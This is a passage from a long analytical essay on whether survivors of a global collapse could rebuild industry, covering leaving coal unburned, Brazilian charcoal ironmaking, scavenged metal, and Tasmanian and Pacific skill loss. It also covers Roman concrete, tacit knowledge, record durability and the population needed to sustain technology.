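Hoyle's claim holds up better for oil. In 1859 Edwin Drake struck oil in Pennsylvania at about 70 feet. Companies now often drill thousands of feet down, sometimes under the sea, or fracture rock with high-pressure fluid to release oil and gas. *Reasons Not to Burn Coal That Have Nothing to Do with Climate*, an essay on MacAskill's proposal, claims that all the easily accessible oil is gone, while some coal could still be dug without geologists or advanced equipment. "All" is probably too strong, but survivors shouldn't count on oil to get industry started.

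Some countries have industrialized without much coal. MacAskill's notes cite Argentina and Brazil, which at first relied mainly on hydropower, oil and gas, and the Philippines, which relied mainly on oil. These cases show that factories can run on other energy, but they are weaker evidence that survivors of a collapse could industrialize the same way. All three countries could buy turbines, drills and engines from places that had already industrialized. Oil and gas are also now harder to reach than surface coal, although rivers could still supply hydropower.

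### Leaving coal for survivors

The usual reason to stop burning coal is climate change, but survivors of a collapse could also use coal left near the surface to restart industry. MacAskill therefore suggested at an Effective Altruism conference that donors might buy a coal mine and leave the coal where it is.

Halstead spent about 50 hours on the idea, talked to more than ten experts and ended up doubtful. Buying a 20-year lease on North Antelope Rochelle would cost more than $6 billion, including compensation for the government's lost royalties and the cost of restoring the land. The plan might also be illegal, because most of the mine's coal belongs to the federal government, which has "use it or lose it" rules that take leases away from owners who don't dig. But Lohkamp and Kyle give the minimum as 1% of the recoverable coal a year. An owner who dug only that much would take a century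 to empty the mine instead of 19 years, though the government might object.

A commenter who seemed to know the industry replied that donors should buy mines that lose money, where a billion tonnes might cost only $10 million to $100 million. Halstead answered that the coal in an uneconomic mine will probably stay in the ground anyway. That objection is fair at today's prices but less convincing over a century, in which prices could rise enough to make the coal worth mining.

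Another commenter estimated how much safety the money would buy. They assumed a 2% chance of a collapse in the relevant period and a 5% chance that industry would then never return, for a combined chance of 0.1%. They guessed that doubling the fossil fuel left in the ground might remove a twentieth of that risk. On these guesses, keeping an extra 1% of the world's coal in the ground would cost about $500 billion and lower the chance of permanent failure by five in a million. The one-twentieth reduction is the weakest guess. Someone who thinks industry can't restart without coal should put it much higher, but the price would be steep even if the benefit were ten times larger.

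*The Case for a Strategic U.S. Coal Reserve for Climate and Catastrophes* proposes mining the coal now and storing it for survivors. The stockpile could sit beside a port or river, and survivors could use it without pumps or shafts. But it would have to be enormous. One exajoule of Wyoming coal, heaped ten metres deep, would cover about six square kilometres. This coal can also heat up and catch fire if nobody tends it.

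The commenter who made the estimate preferred research into clean energy, which could reduce the demand for coal worldwide. By their figures, a government that spent a billion dollars on this research would lower the risk about 20 times as much as a donor who spent the same on coal mines.

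## Brazil's charcoal furnaces and scrap metal: industry without coal

Some survivors would have no coal within reach, because they lived too far from it or because miners had emptied the shallow seams before the collapse. In a 2015 essay for *Aeon*, Lewis Dartnell, an astrobiologist who wrote *The Knowledge*, a guide to rebuilding civilization, asked whether people could build an industrial civilization with no fossil fuels at all. Gizmodo's *Could Post-Apocalyptic Humans Reboot Civilization Without Fossil Fuels?* quotes his answer: "maybe – but it would be extremely difficult."

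The main difficulty is getting enough heat. Smelting metal, melting glass, roasting the ingredients of concrete and making fertilizer all take a great deal of it, and most of it comes from coal, oil and gas. Without these fuels, people would have to burn wood, and woodland takes up land that could grow food. Dartnell argues, in an essay excerpted in Subrealism's *your species cannot reboot its civilizational OS without fossil fuels* (2016), that a growing population needs more food and more fuel from much the same land. Britain ran into this problem in the 16th century and turned to coal. Dartnell thinks a society without coal would do better in parts of Scandinavia or Canada, which have fast streams for electricity and big forests for heat.

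He also doubts that people short of fuel would have tolerated the first steam engines, which wasted nearly all the fuel they burned. That is a bigger problem for a world that never had coal than for survivors, who could copy a late, efficient engine from a museum if they still knew how to make the parts. The shortage of land is harder to overcome. Brazil still makes iron with wood, so we can estimate how much land people would need.

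### Iron from eucalyptus

Brazil has plenty of iron ore but little coal suitable for coke. In the state of Minas Gerais, farmers and companies grow about a million hectares of eucalyptus for charcoal, according to Alba, Moreira and colleagues (2025), *Métricas de carbono do eucalipto destinado à produção de carvão vegetal*. Growers cut the trees after about seven years and let the stumps sprout again. A typical small farm in the study harvests four crops in 25 years before replanting, and the fourth is only 14% smaller than the first.

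Workers then stack the wood in brick kilns and light it with too little air for it to burn completely. The heat drives off water, tar and gas, leaving mostly carbon. Ordinary Brazilian kilns turn about 30% of the wood's weight, and half of its energy, into charcoal, according to *Chemical Composition of Pyroligneous Acid Obtained from Eucalyptus GG100 Clone*.

At the ironworks, charcoal and ore go in at the top of a blast furnace, and fans blow air in near the bottom. The charcoal burns, which melts the iron, and it also forms carbon monoxide, which pulls the oxygen out of the ore:

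Fe₂O₃ + 3CO → 2Fe + 3CO₂

Removing the oxygen from iron ore takes about 0.32 tonnes of carbon per tonne of iron if each carbon atom removes one oxygen atom. Unburnt lumps of charcoal also hold up the ore and leave gaps for the gas to rise through. Charcoal is weaker than coke, and in a very large furnace the weight of the ore would crush it. Brazilian firms therefore use it mainly in small blast furnaces, as *An overview of biochar production techniques and application in iron and steel* notes.

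In 2024, independent ironworks in Minas Gerais made about 3.8 million tonnes of pig iron, the crude iron that comes out of a blast furnace. According to the trade association Sinpacel (2026), pig-iron makers there and in neighbouring Espírito Santo used about 3.0 million tonnes of charcoal that year. These figures give a ratio of roughly 0.8 tonnes of charcoal per tonne of iron, which is probably a little too high because the iron figure covers only Minas Gerais.

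A study of barbecue charcoal gives a better idea of the national total. Brito (2026), in *Carvão Vegetal para Churrasco no Brasil*, worked out from meat consumption and sales of paper sacks that Brazilians grill with 2.2 to 2.4 million tonnes of charcoal a year, about 55% as much as the country's pig-iron makers use. That implies the ironmakers use 4.0 to 4.4 million tonnes, enough for at least five million tonnes of iron. Britain made about 2.3 million tonnes of iron in 1850, less than Brazil's barbecue charcoal alone could have smelted.

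Brazil still makes less iron with charcoal than with coke. The country's steelworks made 26.3 million tonnes of pig iron in 2025, according to Instituto Aço Brasil's *Estatísticas da Indústria do Aço* (2026), most of it with coke from imported coal.

Brazil's charcoal industry also depends on the industrial world around it. Alba and colleagues report that growers use diesel for tractors and log hauling, lime, fertilizer at planting and after each cut, weedkiller, and poison bait for ants. Survivors without these would get less wood from each hectare, but they wouldn't need them to run a furnace. Every blast furnace in Europe burned charcoal until Abraham Darby smelted iron with coke in 1709, and waterwheels worked the bellows. In continental Europe, where wood was less scarce than in Britain, the industry didn't move to coke until the mid-19th century.

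### A forest for Britain's iron

The area of woodland Britain would have needed to make its 1850 iron with charcoal depends on how much charcoal a hectare can yield each year. Brito estimates that the barbecue charcoal takes 400,000 to 500,000 hectares of eucalyptus, or about five tonnes of charcoal per hectare a year. Alba and colleagues report wood yields of 29 to 38 cubic metres per hectare a year, which imply about the same charcoal yield.

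Survivors in a cool climate would do worse. Dartnell says British broadleaf woodland yields four to five tonnes of fuel per acre each year, or about 11 tonnes per hectare. The second column below is based on that yield, assuming that people make charcoal in simple earth-covered heaps and burn twice as much of it per tonne of iron as Brazilians do.

| | Brazilian eucalyptus | British woodland, simple methods |
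| --- | --- | --- |
| Dry wood per hectare per year | 17 tonnes | 11 tonnes |
| Share of weight that becomes charcoal | 30% | 20% |
| Charcoal per hectare per year | 5 tonnes | 2.2 tonnes |
| Charcoal per tonne of iron | 0.8 tonnes | 1.6 tonnes |
| Woodland per tonne of iron per year | 0.16 hectares | 0.73 hectares |
| Woodland for 2.3 million tonnes of iron | 370,000 hectares | 1.7 million hectares |

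The smaller area is slightly bigger than Cornwall. Brazil had about twenty times as much land under eucalyptus in 2024, mostly for pulp and paper. Its statistics agency, IBGE, put the total at 7.7 million hectares. The larger area is about four fifths of Wales, or 7% of Great Britain. It would double if Dartnell's tonnes are freshly cut wood, which is about half water.

Great Britain had about 21 million people in 1850 and made some 110 kg of iron per person, a good part of which it exported. A forest of this size could therefore supply 20 to 30 million people at the level of the early railway age. But matching today's world output of well over a billion tonnes of pig iron a year would take more than 200 million hectares of eucalyptus, about a quarter of Brazil.

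Ironmaking was also only one use of coal. Rodriguez puts Britain's coal output in 1850 at about 50 million tons. Dartnell estimates that a hectare of coppice (trees cut back to the stump and left to regrow) provides as much energy in a year as five to ten tonnes of coal. Replacing all of Britain's coal would therefore have taken 5 to 10 million hectares, a fifth to two fifths of the island, and most of the island was already farmland or poor upland. Waterwheels could have done some of the engines' work, but the shortage of land is still a good reason to think that Britain couldn't have reached its 1850 level of industry on wood alone.

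A collapse that killed most people would leave more forest for each survivor. The world has about four billion hectares of forest, or half a hectare for each person alive. If 80 million people survived, each would have 50 hectares, and more as trees spread over abandoned fields. According to Long Now, a foundation assembling a library for rebuilding civilization, Dartnell thought that wood for heat and renewable power for electricity would be enough only for a fairly small population.

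That population would presumably grow. At 1% a year, it would go from 80 million to 800 million in about 230 years, which would still leave five hectares of forest per person, ten times what people have now. Survivors would therefore have a couple of centuries to build dams or dig deeper coal mines before wood ran short in most of the world, although crowded regions would run short much earlier. The wood supply seems more likely to limit how large an industrial society could get than to prevent one from starting.

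Transporting charcoal wouldn't be a major problem either if the furnaces were small. Charcoal is bulky and crumbles on bumpy roads, so ironmasters built their furnaces near the woods that supplied them. A furnace making 2,000 tonnes of iron a year would need about 1,500 hectares of coppice at the British rate. If a third of the surrounding land were coppice, all of it would lie within four kilometres of the furnace. But matching Britain's output would take more than a thousand such furnaces, scattered across the countryside and far from many of the people who needed the iron.

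### Power without coal

Electricity would be easier to get than heat. Spinning a magnet inside a coil of wire generates it, and people in Bosnia during the war of the 1990s built floating generators from car alternators and other scrap. Dartnell, quoted in Isegoria's *Can civilisation reboot without fossil fuels?* (2015), imagines people attaching generators to windmills and waterwheels, later building wind turbines and dams, and travelling mostly by electric train and tram.

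The first machines would produce little power. Rodriguez reports that researchers fitted a generator to a traditional windmill and got more than 50,000 kilowatt-hours a year, an average of nearly 6 kilowatts. That would light a village or run a workshop. But the average European uses about 40,000 kilowatt-hours of energy a year in all forms, so living as Europeans do now would take a windmill for every one or two people. Water turbines on a good river can produce far more.

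Where there was no river and little wind, survivors could run engines on wood gas. Wood heated with too little air to burn completely gives off carbon monoxide and hydrogen, which an ordinary petrol engine can burn once the gas is cool and clean. About 9,000 vehicles, nearly all in Europe, ran this way at the end of the 1930s. By the end of the Second World War, Germany alone had around 500,000, with about 3,000 stations where drivers could pick up firewood, according to Low-tech Magazine (2010). This suggests people can switch fuels quickly, though the Germans already had the engines and the factories to convert them.

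Wood gas also takes a lot of wood and attention. The US Forest Service tested a generator that could produce nearly 25 kilowatts, and somebody had to tend it the whole time it ran. At about a kilogram of dry wood per kilowatt-hour, it would burn about 220 tonnes a year if it ran constantly, which is what 20 hectares of British coppice grows in a year. Four or five windmills would produce as much electricity and leave the wood for the furnaces.

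Solar panels would help for a while. Lall (2015), in *Re-making a post-apocalyptic world sans fossil fuels?*, quotes Dartnell's estimate that a panel loses about 1% of its output each year and is useless after a few generations. Falling output alone would take longer than that to make a panel useless. If it lost 1% of its remaining output each year, it would still give 60% of its original power after 50 years and 37% after a century. Many would fail sooner, as water got past the seals and corroded the wiring. Survivors couldn't easily replace them, because making solar cells takes much the same processes as making chips. A recovery that took several centuries would have to do without them for most of that time.

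### Why heat is harder

The physicist Tom Murphy explains in Do the Math's *Shedding our Fossil Fuel Suit* why people can't simply make industrial heat from electricity. A toaster makes heat by running current through a metal coil, but a coil hot enough to melt steel would melt too. Fuel doesn't have this problem because it is meant to be used up.

Arc furnaces melt more than a quarter of the world's steel, often 100 tonnes at a time, so Murphy is also wrong, or at least out of date, in saying that an electric arc can heat only a small volume. The furnaces use thick graphite rods that burn away slowly, and workers replace them. The main obstacle for survivors is power. A large furnace can draw 60 megawatts, as much as ten thousand of Rodriguez's windmills produce.

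Smaller furnaces could still save a lot of wood. Around 1910, Swedish engineers at Trollhättan smelted ore in a furnace that was heated by hydroelectricity and used charcoal mainly to remove the oxygen. Such a furnace needs little more than the 0.32 tonnes of carbon required by the chemistry, instead of 0.8 or 1.6. This is a good argument for Dartnell's choice of Scandinavia.

Murphy also points out that nobody has built a major hydroelectric dam without fossil fuels. That is a fair warning about the concrete and earth-moving involved, but dam builders have always had coal or oil and no reason to build without them. Survivors could start with a weir and a small turbine.

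People would have to burn fuel to make cement, bricks and glass, and wood can get hot enough. Potters, lime burners and glassmakers used it for thousands of years, and a kiln burning charcoal or wood gas can reach the 1,450°C or so that modern cement needs. Dartnell considered using mirrors to concentrate sunlight instead, but it is hard to reach blast-furnace temperatures with them, and they need a sunny climate.

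The fuel supply would again limit output. If an early cement kiln used 7 billion joules per tonne, a hectare of British coppice could fuel the production of about 25 tonnes of cement a year. That is much more than the one or two tonnes of iron the same hectare would yield, but a single large dam can contain millions of tonnes of cement. Survivors would probably build in stone, timber and lime mortar for a long time and keep cement for work those materials couldn't do.

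### Cities as mines

Hoyle's argument also covered rich metal ores, but most of the metal people have mined, unlike the coal they have burned, still exists in buildings, machines, cables and rubbish dumps. Much of it is purer than any ore. The figures below are rough.

| Metal | In use worldwide | Metal content of typical ore | Melting point |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Iron and steel | 30 billion tonnes | 30–65% | 1,150°C (cast iron) to about 1,540°C (pure iron) |
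| Aluminium | 1 billion tonnes | about 25% | 660°C |
| Copper | 450 million tonnes | about 0.6% | 1,085°C |

Divided among 80 million survivors, the iron and steel would come to about 375 tonnes per person. If each person used 110 kg a year, as in Britain in 1850, the supply would last about 3,400 years. If only a tenth of the metal could be recovered, it would still last more than three centuries.

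Some of the steel would rust away. Bare steel outdoors loses perhaps 0.03 millimetres a year from each exposed side, and more near the sea. At that rate, a car body one millimetre thick would be gone about 17 years after its paint failed, but a beam ten millimetres thick would last about 170 years. Steel bars inside concrete have some protection from the weather, though according to the notes to *What We Owe The Future*, reinforced concrete starts to degrade after only twenty years. Rodriguez thinks some iron and steel objects could last for thousands of years, which seems right for dry places and thick pieces. Steel that rusted away would leave iron oxide, the main component of iron ore, and a heap of it would be worth smelting.

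Reusing steel takes much less fuel than smelting ore. A blacksmith can reshape a bar or a leaf spring without melting it. Founders can also melt scrap steel with charcoal in a small shaft furnace, where it absorbs carbon and becomes cast iron, which melts at a lower temperature than steel. Cast iron is too brittle for a spring or a blade but good for stoves, pipes and machine frames. In the 1980s, a machinist built a complete metalworking shop from clay, sand, charcoal and scrap metal, and others have since done the same. Rodriguez calls this an imperfect proof of concept, which is fair, because these hobbyists could buy food and didn't have to work out the method.

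Mixed scrap is harder to use. If copper wire goes into the furnace with steel, the copper stays in the metal and can make it crack when workers roll it hot. Modern steels may also contain chromium, nickel or manganese, which a smith can't easily detect. Survivors could avoid most of these problems by starting with rails, beams and reinforcing bars, which are easy to recognize and fairly uniform.

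Hoyle's worry about ore applies most strongly to copper. A reader of Murphy's essay complained that mines now work ore with only 0.2% copper, so companies move tons of earth with diesel machines to get a few pounds of metal. Even at 0.6%, miners have to dig and crush about 170 tonnes of ore for each tonne of copper, which would be very hard with hand tools. But survivors could instead use stripped electric cable, which is almost pure copper, barely corrodes, and melts in a charcoal fire with bellows. The copper now in use would give each of 80 million survivors more than five tonnes, enough to wire many generators.

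Aluminium would be even easier to melt, and it forms a skin of oxide that protects it from the weather. Different alloys would get mixed together, so the castings would vary in strength, but most would do for pots, pulleys and engine housings. Bauxite is plentiful, with world reserves of 29 billion tonnes according to ANM's *Sumário Mineral 2025* (2025), but turning it into metal takes about 14,000 kilowatt-hours per tonne. One of Rodriguez's windmills could supply enough electricity for three or four tonnes a year, so survivors would be using old aluminium long before they made any.

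Scrap is a much less convenient source of the minor metals in electronics. A phone contains dozens of them, some in amounts of a few thousandths of a gram, bonded to glass, plastic and one another. Gold is an exception, because a tonne of circuit boards can hold more than a hundred grams of it, while a tonne of ore often holds only a few. Survivors could also reuse the magnets from motors and hard disks without separating out the neodymium. But recovering indium from old screens, or tantalum from capacitors, takes acids and careful chemistry, and few people would want these metals until they were close to making electronics again. By then they would probably have the chemistry, but the old devices might be scattered or buried too deep to find.

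The species Hoyle had in mind might evolve millions of years from now, when little of this metal would still be in usable lumps. His point about ores is weak when applied to survivors who start within a few centuries. They would have fewer rich ores than the first miners did, but also millions of tonnes of already refined metal.

### Chemicals, sulphur and phosphorus

Oil is also the raw material for many pesticides, plastics and other chemicals. Wood could replace some of it. Baking wood in a closed vessel and cooling the fumes produces methanol, acetone, acetic acid and tar. Distilling the tar produces turpentine, creosote and pitch. Brazil's charcoal makers mostly let these vapours escape. A society with small forests and no oil would have good reason to catch them, though it would get far fewer chemicals, and in much smaller amounts, than a refinery produces from oil.

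People need sulphur to make sulphuric acid, which goes into making fertilizer, batteries and explosives. Miners have taken most of the sulphur from easily reached volcanic deposits. Rodriguez suggests roasting pyrite, or fool's gold, a common mineral made of iron and sulphur, and turning the gas into acid. This takes some skill in chemistry but no rare ingredients. Oil and gas companies also remove sulphur from their fuel and have piled up millions of tonnes of it in blocks in Alberta, so survivors near such stockpiles might not need pyrite.

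Rodriguez considers phosphorus the hardest plant nutrient to obtain, because rain washes much of it off the fields. Crushed bones supply some, and farmers could later treat the bones with sulphuric acid so that crops absorb more. To feed a large population, people would need to find and mine phosphate rock again. She thinks enough remains for several centuries of farming at today's scale, and a much smaller population would use it far more slowly.

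## Tasmania and Roman concrete: how skills are lost and kept

Scrap metal and charcoal are of little use to people who don't know how to use them. Many industrial skills are known only to small groups of specialists, and a collapse could leave nobody alive to teach them. People have lost useful skills before, most famously in Tasmania.

### Tasmania

People reached Tasmania about 34,000 years ago by walking from Australia across land that is now under the sea. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea rose and cut them off, and they stayed cut off until Europeans arrived in the 18th century. In *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that this isolation cost them some of their most useful skills.

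Bone tools are the clearest loss. Tasmanians had them at least 18,000 years ago. At Rocky Cape, archaeologists found one bone tool for every three stone tools from 7,000 years ago, but only one for every fifteen from 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago there were none. Tasmanians had probably used some bone tools to make warm clothes, and Europeans later met people who wore a single wallaby skin over their shoulders in a cool, wet climate. Fish bones also disappear from the sites about 3,800 years ago, though fish had once supplied perhaps a fifth of the meat Tasmanians ate. When Europeans offered them fish, Tasmanians refused it in disgust.

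By then the Tasmanians' whole toolkit had about two dozen items. Australians 200 km to the north had nearly all of these and hundreds more. But Tasmanian stone tools had improved slightly in the meantime, so whatever went wrong affected only some skills.

Henrich's explanation is that a hard skill needs many learners. In his model, N people all try to copy the most skilled person among them. Most fall short, typically by an amount α, because they miss or misunderstand part of what they see. Their results also vary, by an amount β, so a few lucky or inventive learners do better than their teacher, and the next generation copies the best of them. The average skill, z, changes each generation by

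Δz = −α + β(0.577 + ln N)

where ln is the natural logarithm. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(α/β − 0.577).

Suppose α is 8 and β is 1 for a hard skill, such as carving barbed bone points. About one learner in 3,000 then surpasses the teacher. Among 4,000 learners, this happens slightly more than once a generation, and the average skill rises by 0.87. Henrich estimates that Tasmania had about 800 learners, because he leaves out children and older people and assumes that men and women learned different crafts. Among 800, someone surpasses the teacher about once in four generations, and the average skill falls by 0.74. Keeping the average steady takes about 1,670 learners. For an easier skill with an α of 5, it takes 83, so 800 learners would keep improving at it, as Tasmanians did with stone tools.

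The model could also explain why bone tools never came back into lasting use. A clever Tasmanian could have reinvented them, and perhaps many did, but with so few learners, the next generation's copies would have been worse and the skill would have faded again.

### Doubts about the model

Some archaeologists dispute that these losses happened. Everett Bassett suggested that the fish bones came from the stomachs of seals that Tasmanians had butchered. Henrich makes the good reply that seal bones continue in the later layers and fish bones don't, but he accepts that Tasmanians may never have fished. They may also never have had boomerangs or spear-throwers, if mainland Australians invented these after the sea rose. The direct evidence of loss is strong for bone tools and weaker for everything else.

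Others think Tasmanians gave up some habits because they had better ones. Grease on bare skin, for instance, might protect people from the cold better than clothing does. Henrich compares them with the people of Tierra del Fuego, who also lived on seals, birds and shellfish, in an even harsher climate. They greased their skin too, but they also sewed capes and leggings, fished with nets and spears, and made bone-tipped arrows in 14 steps with seven different tools. It is therefore hard to believe that such clothing and tools were useless in Tasmania. The comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of population size. There were at least twice as many Fuegians as Tasmanians, but the Fuegians also kept in touch with larger groups to the north, and one comparison can't separate the effect of population size from that of contact.

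Leiden University's *Population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016) summarizes a broader critique by Krist Vaesen and three colleagues. They found that the Tasmanian evidence conflicts with the models' predictions, and that no data show a society's size directly affecting how fast it innovates. *The Misuse of a Mathematical Model*, a reply to Henrich, argues that such models contradict observations of hunter-gatherers.

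The model's mathematics has problems too. Vaesen, in *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography*, objects to its strong assumptions about how skill varies and how carefully learners choose whom to copy. If each learner copies the best of the 20 people they know, the population size that matters is closer to 20 than to the total. The model also makes exceptional learners fairly common. Henrich got similar results with a different distribution of skill, but that distribution also has a long upper tail. If skill followed a bell curve, extra learners would help less.

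It still seems likely that hard skills need more people than easy ones, but I wouldn't use the formula to work out how many survivors could run a steelworks, or how quickly they could lose the skill. Tasmanians lost their bone tools over more than 3,000 years, through slightly worse copying in each generation. A steelworker without a steelworks can't practise the trade or show it to anyone, so the skill could die out within a few decades.

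### Canoes in the Torres Islands

 

In a 1912 paper, "The Disappearance of Useful Arts", the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers described skills that had been lost on several Pacific islands. The first settlers of the Torres Islands, for example, in the north of what is now Vanuatu, must have come in seagoing canoes. But when Rivers visited the region, their descendants had only bamboo rafts, though they weren't short of wood. The rafts were no good for fishing or for leaving the group.

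The loss seems to have been complete. Frances Awdry's mission history, *In the Isles of the Sea* (1902), also reports that the islanders no longer knew how to make canoes. A raft could carry thirty or forty people, but only in the calmest weather, and one party took most of a day to cross to the next island. The loss was also narrow, since the same islanders, about 800 of them, made what Awdry thought were beautiful arrows, with bone points up to a foot long.

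Rivers suspected that canoe building in the Pacific often belonged to a few specialists, so that one epidemic or war could end it. Seeing other people's canoes might not have been enough to revive the skill, though contact did help elsewhere. People on the nearby Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes, but by the mid-19th century those on the largest island were building crude ones again. Deacon's *Malekula* (1934) reports that on Malekula, farther south, men who had worked on other islands came home and introduced a small outrigger canoe. After a worldwide collapse, survivors could relearn a trade this way only if people somewhere still practiced it.

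Population size alone doesn't explain which islanders kept their canoes. Taumako, in the Solomon Islands, had only about 500 people in 2000, fewer than the Torres Islands a century earlier. Yet *The Art and Craft of a Polynesian Voyaging Canoe* (Wyeth, 2000) reports that its people could still build and sail voyaging canoes by entirely traditional methods. Their nearest inhabited neighbours were 100 nautical miles away, and they had no motor vehicles or shops. The Trobriand Islands of Papua New Guinea have far more people, but *Masawa*, a study of their big seagoing canoes, reports that most villages are gradually losing the knowledge to make them. Perhaps need matters as much as population size, since people who depend on a skill have to keep practising it.

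### Roman concrete

The Romans made concrete from lime, rubble and volcanic ash, and the ash allowed it to set under water. The Pantheon's concrete dome is 43 metres across and has stood for about 1,900 years. Anyone in medieval Rome could go in and see it, yet western Europeans built nothing like it in concrete until modern times.

The loss of Roman concrete was much less complete than the loss of the canoes. Masons never stopped burning lime, and they filled the walls of castles and cathedrals with rubble and mortar. Monks copied the work of the Roman architect Vitruvius, who named the right ash and said how much to mix with the lime. But western Europe lacked an emperor who could pay for giant harbours and baths and have ash shipped from the Bay of Naples. When the English engineer John Smeaton needed a mortar that would set in the sea for the Eddystone lighthouse, he tested limes from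 different quarries and found that the ones containing clay worked best. He finished the lighthouse in 1759, three years after he took the job.

The thousand-year gap is weak evidence that survivors would need a thousand years to relearn how to make something like concrete, though it might take them that long to want it and be able to pay for it.

Vitruvius seems to have left a step out of his recipe. He told builders to soak the lime in water before mixing it. In 2023 a team led by Admir Masic at MIT concluded, from small white lumps in old Roman walls, that builders had often mixed in dry quicklime instead. Water that gets into a crack dissolves these lumps, and the lime then hardens again and seals the crack. People read the recipe for centuries without knowing about this step, which may help explain why the walls lasted.

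### What survivors would inherit

Tasmanians and Torres Islanders had no writing to preserve their skills, whereas survivors today would have some 2.6 million libraries. Most are in schools, and few of those would have a handbook on machine tools, but there are so many libraries that this may not matter much. According to What We Owe The Future, at least 230,000 are in countries, such as Mexico, Indonesia and South Africa, that have no defence pact with a nuclear power. If only one in a hundred of these had useful technical books, and nine tenths of those libraries burned, 230 would remain.

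Survivors could also take machines apart. A patient mechanic can see how the parts of a bicycle, a hand pump or a lathe fit together, measure them and make more. It is harder to tell what steel a gear is made of, or how its teeth were hardened.

Just knowing that something is possible may help survivors a great deal. Metalworkers had copper wire and magnets for centuries before Michael Faraday moved a magnet through a coil in 1831 and produced a current. Survivors would know to try it. Around 1821 Sequoyah, a Cherokee silversmith who couldn't read English, completed a writing system for his own language after about a dozen years' work. He had seen that white people could put speech on paper, and he worked out the rest. Some of the most valuable ideas, such as boiling water to prevent disease, need almost no equipment.

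### What books leave out

In 1845 Sir John Franklin took two ships and more than a thousand books into the Arctic. The ships became trapped in the ice, and the whole crew, more than a hundred men, died in a region where Inuit families had hunted for centuries. Rodriguez, who takes the case from another of Henrich's works, blames the men's ignorance of how the Inuit hunted. Franklin's books didn't cover that, and a book on seal hunting might not have been enough.

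Tacit knowledge is what people learn by working together and can't fully write down, such as the sound of a badly set cutting tool. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories trying to build a new kind of laser. None succeeded from published articles alone, and those that did succeed had talked to or visited people who already had a working laser. Chipmaking depends heavily on tacit knowledge.

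A more worrying example comes from the American nuclear weapons programme. Its factories stopped making a classified material called Fogbank around 1989. When the government wanted more in the 2000s, it had old warheads to examine, but few records, and most of the people who had made the material were gone. The first new batches failed. Engineers eventually discovered that the material needed an impurity, which the old process had left in and modern cleaning removed. The original workers hadn't known the impurity mattered, so they couldn't have written that down. The engineers took years to recover a skill that had lapsed for about two decades, even with a large budget and an industrial economy behind them.

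In Henrich's model, a good manual would lower α, because learners would miss less of what the teacher does. If it lowered α from 8 to 6 in the earlier example, the break-even point would drop from about 1,670 learners to about 230. But learners in the model always have a teacher. Rodriguez thinks recovery would become much harder once everyone who had seen modern systems at work was dead. A machinist who was 30 at the time of the collapse might have 40 years to train apprentices, if farmers could spare the food. Survivors would need smiths, midwives and pump repairers straight away, so those trades would probably be passed on, but few villages would feed an expert in turbine blades.

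### How long records last

Survivors couldn't rely on stored books for long, because most books printed between about 1850 and the 1980s are on acidic paper, which turns brittle. The figures below are rough and assume dry storage.

| Record | Life without care | What a reader needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Acidic paper | 50–150 years | Daylight |
| Acid-free paper | Several centuries | Daylight |
| Hard disks and memory sticks | 5–20 years | Power and a working computer |
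| Magnetic tape | 10–30 years | Power and a matching tape drive |
| Modern microfilm | Up to 500 years | A lens and a lamp |
| Etched nickel or fired clay | Thousands of years | A microscope, or just daylight if the text is large |

AI models hold a great deal of technical knowledge too, but as files they would last no longer than the disks.

A leaking roof can destroy a library faster than acid does. If fire, damp, insects and people burning books for fuel ruined 3% of the remaining libraries each year, about 520 of the 230,000 libraries outside the nuclear alliances would be left after 200 years, and probably none after 500. If recovery took more than a couple of centuries, people would have to copy the useful books, as monks copied Vitruvius. They could do this with a hand press and rag paper, which are both much easier to make than a steam engine.

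Several groups have made records that should outlast any library. The Long Now Foundation etched about 13,000 pages on more than 1,500 languages into a nickel disk. The writing around the edge starts at a readable size and shrinks as it spirals inward, so whoever finds it knows to look for a magnifying glass. Memory of Mankind, a project in Austria, is storing printed ceramic tablets in a salt mine at Hallstatt. GitHub, a website where programmers share code, put 21 terabytes of software on film in 2020 and stored it in a disused coal mine on Svalbard, in the Arctic. The Arch Mission Foundation sent a nickel library to the Moon in 2019, but the lander carrying it crashed.

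These projects have mostly solved durability, but survivors also have to find the archive, understand it and have a use for it. A farmer in Argentina won't get to Svalbard, and a society able to retrieve a library from the Moon would already have recovered. Source code is useless to people without computers. Researchers have done much less work on how to explain a lathe to future readers whose language doesn't exist yet. Thousands of copies of a practical handbook, printed on good paper and kept in ordinary towns, would probably do more for recovery than one indestructible disk.

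### How many people industry needs

If 1% of today's people survived, they would number about 80 million. MacAskill's What We Owe The Future estimates that the world had about as many people in 2500 BC, assuming steady growth from four million in 10,000 BC. Egyptians had just built the Great Pyramid, so a population that size can support cities, writing and large public works. But the researcher Matthew van der Merwe points out in the book's notes that shrinking to a low population isn't the same as starting with one. MacAskill illustrates this with his own weight, since 20 kg was healthy when he was six but would kill him now.

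A catastrophe that killed 99.9% of people would leave eight million. Great Britain had seven or eight million people in 1750, shortly before it industrialized, so that could be enough to industrialize again if the survivors all lived in one place and could trade as the British did. But they would be scattered; if deaths were spread evenly, Britain would have about 70,000 survivors and India about 1.4 million.

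If half of those 1.4 million Indians worked and four in five workers farmed, 140,000 people would be left to do everything else, including weaving, building, carting, teaching and fighting. They could keep some ironworks and printing shops going, but a factory that makes only ball bearings would struggle, because it needs thousands of customers who build machines. With 80 million survivors worldwide, India would have 14 million people, including 1.4 million working outside farming, and would look much more like a country that could industrialize.

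Nobody has a good estimate of how many people it takes to keep today's technology going. The novelist Charles Stross guessed in 2010 that it takes at least 100 million. If that is right, even 80 million survivors would lose some of it at first, though far fewer people could run an economy of iron, steam and simple electrical equipment.

How well the survivors keep in touch could matter more than how many there are. Rodriguez imagines eight million people split into 800 separate groups of 10,000. Even if each group had a 99% chance of dying out, the chance of losing them all would be about 1 in 3,000, assuming their fates were independent. Scattering people this way protects the species but makes skills easier to lose. Tasmania had about 4,000 people when Europeans arrived. A group of 10,000 would be only two and a half times as large, and might have one dentist's drill and nobody who can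 repair it. Ships, horses and radios would let groups share their specialists, so these may be among the most valuable things for survivors to maintain.

### Would the population grow back?

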